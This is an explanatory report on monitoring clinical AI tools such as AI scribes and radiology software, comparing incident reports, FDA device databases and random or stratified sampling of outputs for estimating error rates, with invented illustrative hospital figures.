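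If all these remedies worked perfectly, the illustrative hospital would receive 160 reports a month, one for every error that a doctor caught in a draft. It would still receive almost no reports of the 40 errors in signed notes, because nobody has noticed them. Training might help a little. A hospital that knows its scribe gets doses wrong can tell doctors to check every dose, and Joyce and colleagues recommend updating users on known risks as they emerge. But such training focuses on errors the hospital already knows about, and it requires more of the vigilance that people are bad at sustaining. MedStar keeps its reporting option as an immediate precaution while it builds a recurring assessment of the AI tools themselves.

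## What incident reports can and cannot show

The illustrative hospital receives four reports a month about its AI scribe, which makes 200 clinically significant errors in that time. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = number of outputs × error rate × share of errors reported

If the AI scribe writes 10,000 drafts in a month, 2% of them contain an error, and doctors report 2% of those errors, the hospital receives four reports. Eight reports the following month could mean that the scribe made twice as many errors per draft, that doctors used it for twice as many visits, or that they became twice as likely to report an error. All figures for this hospital, including those in the table, are invented.

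| What changed | Drafts | Error rate | Share reported | Errors | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 2% | 2% | 200 | 4 |
| More use | 20,000 | 2% | 2% | 400 | 8 |
| More errors per draft | 10,000 | 4% | 2% | 400 | 8 |
| More trust in reporting | 10,000 | 2% | 4% | 200 | 8 |

The doubling may also be due to chance. If reports arrive independently at an average of four a month, about one month in 20 will have eight or more even if nothing has changed.

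To separate the three explanations, the hospital needs two more numbers. The software's log gives the number of drafts, and a random sample of drafts, checked against the recordings, gives the error rate. The share of errors reported is the number of reports divided by the number of errors (drafts times error rate). If the log still shows 10,000 drafts and the sample still shows errors in 2% of them, the share reported has risen from 2% to 4%, which is good news. With the log alone, the hospital can rule out heavier use but cannot tell whether the scribe is making more errors or doctors are reporting a larger share of them.

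When the number of reports rises, their content gives some clues to the cause. If more doctors are reporting, and about smaller matters, trust has probably risen. If the usual reporters are sending more, and all of it concerns one drug or began after an update, the software is the more likely cause. These clues are weak when a few people file most of the reports, as at UCSF, because the number can fall when one of them is on holiday, which can look like an improvement in the scribe. According to The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, reports about a drug or vaccine also jump when it is in the news, and this can be mistaken for a new danger.

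### Device reports in the United States

National figures have the same weakness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes medical device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and importers have narrower duties, and clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

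FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the reports to estimate how often events happen, follow rates over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the database does not record how often each device is used. In March 2026 FDA launched a single search system to replace MAUDE and its other databases. The new system makes reports easier to find but still lacks usage figures.

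Even the number of events is uncertain. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, MAUDE holds four records of it. A single record can also cover many events, because some manufacturers may file summary reports. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports covering 159,503 events across all kinds of devices. In 423 of the reports, manufacturers had entered "1" as the number of events, which undercounted the events by 11,902. More than half of the summary reports missed the FDA's 30-day deadline.

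*From model failure to system harm* cites an early analysis of AI reports in MAUDE that covered 266 events involving machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021. Of these, 66% were hazards, 16% involved harm and 4% were near misses. These percentages should not be read as the usual outcomes of AI errors, because errors by an algorithm were the main cause of only 25 events. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184, many of them mechanical failures such as parts that moved unexpectedly. Near misses are rare in the database partly because few meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

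A 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine* found that 34.5% of 429 reports about AI-enabled devices had too little information to judge whether the AI had played a part. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices. None of these reports gave the event's location, and about a third lacked its date. 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

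The 943 reports were also concentrated in a few products. A laboratory system that identifies bacteria accounted for 319 and a blood glucose monitor for 275, so two product types produced 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but the four most-reported product types in their own table add up to 82%. They add that these manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* gives a clear example. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning system, had reported small problems with its own product more than 90 times, and none led to a recall. A hospital that chose the software with the fewest reports would be avoiding the most candid manufacturer.

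### Devices with no reports

Hardian Health also listed ten categories of stand-alone AI software, covering 244 devices, for which it found no reports or recalls. Either nobody uses these devices, or they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. Hardian Health favours the last explanation, which is surely right for most of the devices, since radiologists do use such tools and no tool for finding cancers is always correct. The count of zero is slightly wrong, though, because Babic and colleagues list two reports in one of the ten categories, software that moves urgent scans up the reading list. Researchers can easily miss reports because regulators' databases have no codes that mark a device as AI, a problem that *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes.

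Recalls offer a partial test of whether devices with no incident reports are safe. In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a product that breaks the regulator's rules. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices and searched for each one in MAUDE and in the safety notices of 18 European countries.

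| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| Both | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |

Devices with reports were much more likely to be recalled, so reports carry information. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no report or notice in either source. Either their makers learned of the problems in some other way, perhaps from their own testing, or the search missed the reports.

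Recalls are an imperfect measure too. An earlier study of 950 AI devices linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, of which 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, according to TechTarget. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the study left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. A supplier that corrects its model in a routine update therefore has a cleaner record than one that issues a recall for the same fault. MedTech Dive reported that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a reason to watch a new product most closely in its first year.

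### TruDi before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, most of which allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing. One lawsuit alleges that the product was arguably safer before AI was added.

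Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them.

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four years, roughly a ninefold increase in the annual rate. Device reporting in general also grew, from about 1.3 million FDA records a year for 2018 to 2020 to 2.7 million a year for 2022 to 2025, but that growth might account for a doubling and hardly for a ninefold rise. The rest could come from worse software, from many more operations with TruDi, or from surgeons and the company reporting more readily after injuries and lawsuits drew attention to it.

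Integra is right that the reports do not prove the AI caused the injuries. Leaks of brain fluid and injuries to arteries are known complications of sinus surgery, with or without AI. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the reports instead allege that the system gave the wrong position for the instrument, which could be due to the AI, another part of the same software or the way staff had set up the system. However, this lack of proof is not evidence that the AI is safe, and a jump of this size is a good reason to investigate.

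An investigator would need the number of TruDi operations before and after the change, and the software version used in each reported case. They could then compare the rate of injuries per operation with the rate for navigation systems without AI. Running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases would be more direct, because it would show whether they display different positions on the screen.

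Investigation sometimes clears the software. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart scan was analysed by HeartFlow in 2019, with a negative result. The patient later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. MAUDE lists the event as an injury, but HeartFlow found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. The only two deaths among the 943 reports involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither family's account suggested that the monitor was to blame.

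### What a single report can do

Some failures come to light only because somebody reports them. In five of the 266 early events, people used a home heart monitor while having a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, so the result may have been correct each time, and a reviewer checking a sample of its outputs could have passed all five. One user reported that the result led them to delay seeking emergency care. That report showed that people can take a normal rhythm to mean a healthy heart, a hazard that no measure of accuracy would have revealed.

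A serious fault may also produce very few reports. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a platform that lets staff monitor patients remotely, but in both the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A chart of monthly totals would hide such reports, so somebody has to read them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends event reporting for AI in general because it can reveal rare but severe failures, and kinds of misuse that nobody foresaw in testing.

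An incident report can protect patients at other hospitals if it goes to somebody who can warn those hospitals. ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 ECRI extended it to errors by AI tools. The service is free and confidential, and it accepts errors caught before they reached a patient. If ECRI's investigators find a safety risk, they send a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. The network covers AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so it can take reports about a scribe that falls outside MAUDE because its supplier does not market it as a medical device. Reporting to ECRI does not replace any report that the law requires, and ECRI cannot calculate error rates from the reports because it does not know how many times the tools were used.

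If one good report is enough to expose a fault, it may seem pointless to collect reports of the other 196 errors at the illustrative hospital. A wrong dose has the same cause whether four doctors report it or 200 do, and a safety team with 200 forms to read would have less time to investigate each one.

This objection is correct when the purpose is to discover a type of error that people can notice. If each error has a 2% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report from *n* errors is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For a type of error that the scribe makes five times a month, this is about 10% in a month and 70% in a year. If 50 hospitals use the same scribe and pool their reports, they will have 250 such errors a month between them, and the chance of at least one report within the month is over 99%. Pooling reports nationally therefore helps more to discover such errors than pressing the doctors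 at one hospital to report everything.

Pooling reports works less well for errors that are hard to notice, such as those in signed notes. The illustrative hospital receives only about one report of an error in a signed note every 16 months. If the scribe leaves out a symptom, the omission may never be reported.

Incident reports cannot reliably show how common an error is, whether one clinic or patient group has more errors than another, or whether a correction worked. Suppose a hospital usually gets one report a month about wrong doses, and the supplier releases an update meant to fix them. Even if the update changed nothing, the next two months would pass without a report by chance about one time in seven. More complete reporting would help, but a random sample of the system's drafts can answer these questions without requiring every doctor to report every error.

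The practical conclusion is to ask for fewer, better reports. Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring reports only for a narrow class of severe events and keeping the rest voluntary. A hospital could require staff to report any AI error that harmed a patient or influenced treatment, and let them choose whether to report anything else that seems new or strange.

### What a report should contain

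MAUDE's public fields include a device's lot number, its expiry date and whether it is for single use, which are useful for physical devices such as catheters. They have no separate field for the software's version, input or output, so an investigator can learn these only if the reporter described them in the free text. The version matters because software changes often. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had gone through version updates.

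The following fields would make a report usable by somebody who was not there. The examples are invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version, date and time | Scribe, version 4.2, 3 March, 10:14 | Shows whether the fault began with an update |
| Input | Recording of the visit, language, template chosen | Allows somebody to run the case again |
| Output as first produced | Draft giving the dose as 10 mg | Preserves the error after the doctor edits the note |
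| Correct content, and how the reporter knows | 5 mg, heard from the patient | Lets a second person check the claim |
| What the user did | Corrected the dose before signing | Separates a near miss from an error in the record |
| Effect on the patient | None | Determines the class of event and its urgency |
| Number of outputs in the same period | 10,000 drafts in March | Gives a rate of reports per use |

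A doctor needs to supply only the correct content, what she did and any effect on the patient. The input recording is the most urgent of the other fields to save, because a hospital or supplier may delete it after a fixed period, and without it nobody can tell whether the scribe misheard the dose or the patient misspoke. Since recordings contain private information, the hospital should keep the original and remove identifying details from anything it sends outside.

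Running the case again is a useful test, but a language model may produce a different draft from the same recording. One correct draft therefore does not show that the incident report was mistaken, and the investigator should repeat the run several times on the version that made the error. The reporting form must also accept "no output" as an answer. Otherwise, the radiographer in the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case of a child's head scan could not submit a report.

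## How to choose which outputs to review

The illustrative hospital can estimate how often its AI scribe makes clinically significant errors from a random sample of drafts, but not from four incident reports a month. In prospective sampling, the hospital has to choose the drafts by a rule fixed in advance, whether or not anybody has complained about them. The rule specifies the list to draw from, the sampling unit, the selection method, the timing and the number of notes. Mistakes in the list or the selection method are the most serious because sampling more notes does not correct them. All figures for the hospital are again invented.

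### The list, the unit and the draw

A list of the month's signed notes is easy to get, but it leaves out drafts that doctors deleted and rewrote from scratch, which probably include some of the scribe's worst work. The software's log includes those drafts but leaves out visits for which the scribe produced nothing, so somebody should also compare the log with the list of appointments. The Royal College of Radiologists similarly asks departments to check whether an imaging tool is processing all the relevant scans.

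Lists also go out of date. American laboratories recheck a tenth of the cervical smears their staff read as negative. Some now test for human papillomavirus (HPV) first and examine the cells only if the result calls for it. According to CAP Today, the College of American Pathologists has changed its inspection checklist so that the recheck includes these smears. Similarly, a hospital that extends its scribe to a new clinic needs to add that clinic to the list.

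The unit of review is one draft note for one visit. Reviewers could instead count single statements or whole patients. Rates based on different units are not comparable, because a note with three wrong doses counts as one faulty note but three faulty statements.

Notes by the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so the sample should come from the whole list rather than a few convenient clinics. If reviewers take *m* notes from each doctor, for a total of *n*, and the correlation between two notes by the same doctor is ρ, the sample gives as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent notes. With 30 notes from each of ten doctors and a correlation of 0.05, the 300 notes give as much information as about 122 independent ones.

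A computer should draw the sample, giving every note the same known chance of selection, which is 3% if the hospital reviews 300 of 10,000. Taking the first ten notes every Monday would miss the end of Friday's clinic, when doctors are tired. Reviewers must not replace a sampled note because its recording is long or noisy, since the scribe probably performs worst on those recordings. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) requires a random selection from the total caseload in cervical screening, including women at increased risk, which helps prevent a similar preference for easier cases. Doctors should not know which visits are in the sample until they have signed the notes, or they will check those drafts more carefully than usual.

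### When to review, and what to keep

According to the reference site PathologyOutlines, laboratories recheck smears before issuing the result, so they can correct a mistake before it affects the patient. With an AI scribe, though, if a reviewer corrected the draft before the doctor saw it, nobody would learn whether the doctor would have caught the error. Reviewing notes within a few days of the doctor signing them is a reasonable compromise, provided that the reviewer tells the doctor at once about any wrong dose still in the record. With a new system, a hospital may prefer to review every output at first and a sample later, as in Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals.

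For each sampled visit, the hospital needs the recording, the scribe's first draft, the signed note and the model version. Without the version number, reviewers can't tell which version produced each note if the supplier updates the model mid-month. The hospital should also record each note's chance of selection, which it will need later if some notes were more likely to be selected than others.

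Recordings of consultations are sensitive, and keeping 10,000 a month so that reviewers can check 300 is hard to justify. If the computer draws the sample on the day of each visit, the hospital can keep the sampled recordings until the review is finished and delete the rest on the usual schedule.

### Reviewing the draft and the signed note together

In paired sampling, a reviewer checks the AI's draft and the doctor's signed note from the same visit against the recording. Errors in the draft measure the AI's performance alone, while errors left in the signed note measure the AI and the doctor together. Errors that appear only in the draft are the ones the doctor caught. The 300 sampled visits should yield about 6 errors in the drafts and 1 in the signed notes.

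Reviewing both drafts and signed notes shows where to intervene. Suppose another hospital also has 40 errors a month entering the record, but its scribe makes only 50 and its doctors catch 10. The two hospitals would look identical if only signed notes were reviewed. But the first has an error-prone scribe and fairly careful doctors, while the second has a much better scribe and doctors who catch only one error in five, perhaps because they hardly read the drafts.

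Reviewers should follow each error from the draft to the signed note and not just subtract one error total from the other, because doctors also introduce errors. If a doctor corrects a wrong dose in the draft but types the wrong knee, both versions contain one error and the difference is zero.

The share of errors that doctors catch is much harder to estimate than the error rate, because only notes with errors can be used to estimate it. If doctors corrected 5 of the 6 errors in a month's sample, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 44% to 97%. After a year, with 58 of 72 errors corrected, it would run from about 70% to 88%. A hospital with dozens of doctors will sample only a handful of notes from each in any month, far too few to judge an individual, and the hospital should tell the doctors this.

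### How many notes to review

Reviewing 300 drafts a month takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. If the error rate is 2%, a random sample of 300 should contain about 6 errors, but the count will vary by chance between 2 and 11 in about 19 months out of 20. If reviewers find 6, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 90 to 430 errors in a month of 10,000 drafts.

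To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d* either way, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives a sample of about 750 notes. For a margin of half a point it gives about 3,000, because halving the margin quadruples the sample size. The total number of drafts is not in the formula and matters little unless the sample is a large part of that total, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule for measuring a rate. Reviewing 10% of drafts would give 1,000 notes at the illustrative hospital, which is ample for most purposes, but only 20 at a small clinic with 200 drafts a month, which is close to useless.

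A random sample with no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. After 300 notes with no errors, the limit is about 1%, so a scribe that writes 10,000 notes a month could still be making 100 errors a month.

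*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) relied on a much smaller sample. The paper is about software that extracts information from clinical trial protocols. Two experts checked a language model's decisions about individual data items. They confirmed all 24 decisions in a random sample and 35 of the 40 about which the model was least confident. The paper concludes that its method is about as accurate as having people do all the work. But finding no errors in a random sample of 24 is compatible with an error rate of almost 12%, close to the 12.5% found among the low-confidence decisions.

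Rare errors require far larger samples. If an error occurs once in 2,000 notes, the illustrative hospital's scribe makes it five times a month, and a monthly sample of 300 notes has a 14% chance of including at least one instance. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 6,000 reviews, which would take 20 months. A year of sampling has about an 84% chance of finding the error, compared with 70% for the hospital's own incident reports. Pooled reports from many hospitals would find it faster, but doctors seldom notice omissions, so sampling may be the only method that works for those.

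### Looking where errors are common

A reviewer who finds 6 errors in 300 random notes might find more in the same number of notes by focusing on those where errors are more likely. Suppose that 2,000 of the month's 10,000 notes involve a change of medication, and that 6% of those drafts are wrong, compared with 1% of the other 8,000. The groups contain 120 and 80 errors, which add up to the usual 200. In stratified sampling, the hospital decides how many notes to take from each group, called a stratum, and draws from each one separately.

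The table compares ways to divide 300 reviews. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated and the true overall error rate.

| Medication notes | Other notes | Errors expected | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60, by chance | About 240, by chance | 6 | 0.81 |
| 110 | 190 | 8.5 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 100 | 13 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0 | 18 | No overall estimate |

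If the hospital reviews 200 medication notes and 100 other notes, it finds 13 errors instead of the 6 it would find in a simple random sample of 300. Dividing 13 by 300 gives 4.3%, more than twice the true rate, because medication notes make up two-thirds of the sample but only a fifth of all notes. The hospital has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all notes: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. Although this estimate is based on twice as many errors, it is slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample, because each of the 100 other notes represents 80 notes. One extra error among them raises the overall estimate by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for an extra error among the medication notes.

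The best division for measuring the rate is about 110 and 190. It comes from Neyman allocation, which takes more notes from a group if the group is large or its results vary widely. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider this method generally infeasible for deployed software, because it requires knowing how much the results vary in each group before anyone has reviewed them. They assume that each group gets reviews in proportion to its size. Proportional division is sensible in the first month, but a hospital with half a year of reviews has a fair idea of which notes are risky and can use that knowledge to divide its reviews.

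Finding errors and measuring their rate therefore call for different samples. A team that wants examples of wrong doses to send to the supplier should read only medication notes and expect 18 errors. A team that wants to know whether the scribe is safe enough must spend much of its time reading notes that are almost all correct. A hospital that needs both could review 200 random notes and add 100 medication notes, for about 10 errors in all. It can estimate the overall error rate from the 200 random notes without weighting. Weighting and using all 300 notes gives a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, slightly lower than that of a simple random sample of the same size.

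The hospital should sort the notes into risk groups using a source other than the draft, such as the prescribing system. If it searched the drafts for mentions of medication, a visit where the scribe left out a dose change would be put in the low-risk group.

### Letting software choose

Software can also predict which individual outputs are wrong. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested this on 136 patients. A language model identified when each patient moved from one line of therapy to the next, and clinicians reviewed its answers. Using the study's method to choose whom to review next, clinicians brought the error rate among the remaining patients down to 5% after 63 reviews. Reaching the same rate took 84 reviews when patients were chosen by the model's confidence and 112 when they were chosen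 at random.

This is strong evidence for targeting if the aim is to correct errors. But knowing when the remaining error rate has reached 5% requires the right answers for patients nobody has reviewed. Researchers can obtain those answers for a test, but a hospital using the software cannot, so it would need to review a random sample of the remaining patients to know when to stop.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro target suspicious outputs while still estimating the overall error rate. Their method, importance sampling, selects suspicious-looking outputs more often and gives less weight to errors in outputs that were more likely to be selected. They tested it within strata on six datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, the classifier was wrong 2.5% of the time, close to the illustrative scribe's rate. With 50 reviewed cases, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because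 the suspicion scores were poor, but adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On images of handwritten digits, the efficiency gain was ninefold. The benefit depends on how well the scores predict errors, which a hospital cannot know until it has reviewed some outputs at random.

A second language model could rate every draft. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to the common practice of checking that such a judge agrees with experts on a convenient set of cases and then dropping the experts. Kim proposes that the judge rate all *N* outputs while people rate a random share π of them. The estimate starts from the judge's ratings and corrects them by the errors that people find. It stays valid even if the judge is poor, because the hospital set the chance of human review itself. If *R*² is the share of the variation in human ratings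 that the judge's ratings predict, the result is as precise as *n*\* human reviews alone when

1/n\* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π]

In Kim's example, a judge with an *R*² of 0.7 rates 2,000 outputs, and 65 human reviews then give an estimate as precise as 200 would without the judge. If *n* human reviews are needed without the judge, at least *n*(1 − *R*²) are still needed with it, however many outputs it rates.

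A judge reduces human reviews by less when errors are rare. Suppose a judge at the illustrative hospital catches 80% of the scribe's errors and wrongly flags 2% of the good drafts. Because good drafts are so common, more than half of its flags would be false, and its *R*² would be only about 0.35. The hospital would need about 200 human reviews instead of 300. Kim also suggests having people review more of the outputs on which the judge is unreliable, but most hospitals can do without this, because Kim finds that it reduces reviews by at most about 13% in the cases examined, and often by much less.

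### What convenient samples leave out

Ratings that users volunteer are the easiest sample to collect. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model built into the health records of an academic medical centre, where staff could give each answer a thumbs up or down. Staff rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Nurses rated answers much more often than average, while residents (doctors in training) used the system a lot but rarely rated its answers. About 39% of the rated answers in the test period were thumbs down. That figure cannot be assumed to hold for the unrated 98%, and it is not an error rate, since users also reject correct answers that do not suit them.

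Selecting outputs by what the AI concluded is a less obvious mistake. The Royal College's example protocol for auditing a tool that detects a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays has two versions. In the simple audit, a reviewer looks at every X-ray the tool flagged and counts how many flags were right. The in-depth audit involves searching the radiologists' reports for mentions of a pneumothorax and comparing them with the tool's results, with an expert settling any disagreements.

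Suppose that 100 of 5,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, divided as in the table, and that the tool also flags 40 X-rays that do not show one. These numbers are invented too.

| | Radiologist reports it | Radiologist misses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags it | 76 | 4 |
| AI misses it | 14 | 6 |

The simple audit covers 120 flagged X-rays. The tool flagged 80 of them correctly, so its positive predictive value is 67%. This figure matters because false flags waste radiologists' time. But the audit includes none of the 20 cases the tool missed. If an update raised the misses from 20 to 40 and cut the false flags from 40 to 30, the tool would be right on 60 of 90 flags, and its positive predictive value would still be 67%.

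The in-depth audit also finds the 14 cases that only the radiologist saw. It estimates the tool's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, at 80 out of 94, or 85%. The true figure is 80%, because the audit doesn't find the six cases that both the tool and the radiologist missed. The protocol counts their agreement that there is no pneumothorax as a true negative. This error inflates the radiologists' sensitivity even more, from 90% to 96%.

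The College recommends running the audit first in shadow mode, with the tool's results hidden from clinicians. The department can then calculate the enhanced detection rate, the share of all confirmed cases that only the AI found, which here is 4 out of 94. Shadow mode also keeps the two readings independent. Once the tool is live, a radiologist may look less carefully at an X-ray without a flag. If radiologists then missed 7 of the 14 cases that the tool also misses, the department would confirm only 87 cases, and the tool's apparent sensitivity would rise from 85% to 92% even though the tool had not improved.

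Only a review of X-rays that both called clear can reveal shared misses, and this takes a lot of expert time. In the example, an expert would have to reread about 1,900 of the 4,866 such X-rays, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six shared misses. Following up patients takes less work. The College prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard, with follow-up imaging as another option. If a patient returns two days later with a large pneumothorax, that is a good reason to look again at the first X-ray. Follow-up gives a minimum number of misses, not a rate, because some patients recover or go to another hospital.

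### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

Reviewing disagreements between the AI and the radiologist helps find errors only while both read the image. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines software that would report X-rays as normal without a human reader. UK law currently prohibits this, although one such product has European approval. If it were allowed, there would be no disagreements to audit for these X-rays, and Nash, Vaz and colleagues expect incident reports to be too few to replace those audits. They suggest that radiologists could report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

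The paper cites studies in which such tools correctly identified more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but only 28% to 67% of normal ones. For example, if 4,000 of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, a tool that correctly identified 99% of the abnormal ones and half of the normal ones would report 3,040 as normal, and 40 of those (1.3%) would be abnormal. A random sample of 300 X-rays reported as normal would contain about four misses, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. Many of the misses would be minor, however. If one in 1,000 of the X-rays reported as normal showed a cancer, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. That is nearly all of them, so the review would cancel most of the saving in work.

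A department could build up the sample over many months, or take more X-rays from patients at higher risk, such as smokers with a cough, and weight the results. Mixing the sampled X-rays into radiologists' ordinary lists could also help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose that sense, and suggest randomly allocating them some normal ones.

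The same need arises wherever software decides which cases a person will see. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a system that accepts some cases without review and defers others to clinicians. The paper says hospitals must keep measuring the error rate among accepted cases after launch, whatever pre-launch tests showed, and must not copy another hospital's cutoffs. Hospitals cannot get that rate by reviewing the deferred cases, which clinicians see anyway.

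### Rechecking a tenth of negative smears

Cervical screening has the same problem, because nobody normally looks again at a smear that a laboratory has read as negative. Under rules made after the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, American laboratories must recheck 10% of the smears their staff read as negative. Laboratory standards apply the 10% requirement to each screener separately, so that some of every screener's work is rechecked.

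The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997) explains how rechecking negative smears can measure a laboratory's false-negative rate, which is the number of abnormal smears it missed divided by all the abnormal smears. If screeners find 20 abnormal smears among 1,000, and a recheck of the other 980 finds 5 more, the rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%. If the laboratory rechecked only a random 10% of those 980, it would have about a 41% chance of finding any of the five. Only a random recheck can give this rate or support a comparison between laboratories, though the agency considers a focused review useful for locating problems.

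Published false-negative rates for cervical smears range from less than 1% to 93%, according to CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, partly because researchers selected the smears in different ways. One university hospital rechecked 3,962 negative smears from a single year, some chosen at random and some from high-risk patients, and found that 0.28% were wrong. It also rechecked 422 earlier smears from women who were later found to have serious lesions, and judged 25.8% of those abnormal. A hospital that reviews AI scribe notes only after a patient has been harmed will also find a high proportion of errors, and it can't use that figure to estimate the error rate across all its notes.

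The 10% rule has been a poor way to find mistakes. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) compared it with stratified rechecking, in which the laboratory rechecked every negative smear from clinics where more than 20% of results were abnormal and 5% of those from other clinics. The false-negative fraction was 5.9% in the targeted groups, against 3% in a random tenth of all negatives. In *Role of re-screening of cervical smears in internal quality control*, Baker, Melcher and Smith (1995) gave all 117,890 negative smears a quick second look, which found far more missed cases than rechecking a random 10%. According to *Technological advances*, all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones were using this method by the time Wales introduced its screening programme in 1999. Welsh laboratories varied in how long they spent on each slide, and the programme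 later standardised the method.

Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*, tried both methods in São Paulo on the same 3,067 samples that had first been read as negative. A quick look at all of them found 77 abnormal samples, and a full recheck of 370 found 22. The researchers call the 10% method inefficient and ask why only a tenth of women should get this level of care. That objection is fair if the recheck is meant to protect each woman individually.

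However, if 22 of the 370 samples in the smaller, random set were abnormal, the full set probably contained about 180, so the quick look missed more than half of them. The two methods work well together because reviewers can correct many results with the quick look and use the random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

Even a random sample reveals only the errors that its reviewers catch. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that most American laboratories estimate their sensitivity from rechecks at well above 95%, while large blinded studies put it at around 80%. They attribute the gap mainly to second readers missing most of the errors that the first readers missed.

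## How to decide that a sampled output is wrong

Once the illustrative hospital has drawn its 300 notes, reviewers have to decide which ones contain a clinically significant error. This is easy if the patient said 5 mg and the draft lists 10 mg. It is harder if the note has an allergy under the wrong heading, a calendar date where the patient said "yesterday", or no mention of a symptom that the doctor did not follow up. The hospital needs a review standard, which is a written rule for deciding whether an output contains an error worth counting. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed notes by three AI scribes and found that the choice of standard changed the result far more than the choice of scribe. All figures for the illustrative hospital and its reviewers are invented.

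### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who reads only the note cannot tell whether a dose of 10 mg in it is correct, so the hospital keeps the recording of each sampled visit. The scribe's transcript is quicker to read, but if the software transcribed the dose incorrectly, the note will contain the same error. One compromise is to read the whole transcript but listen to the recording only where the conversation covers drugs, doses or allergies, or where the transcript makes no sense.

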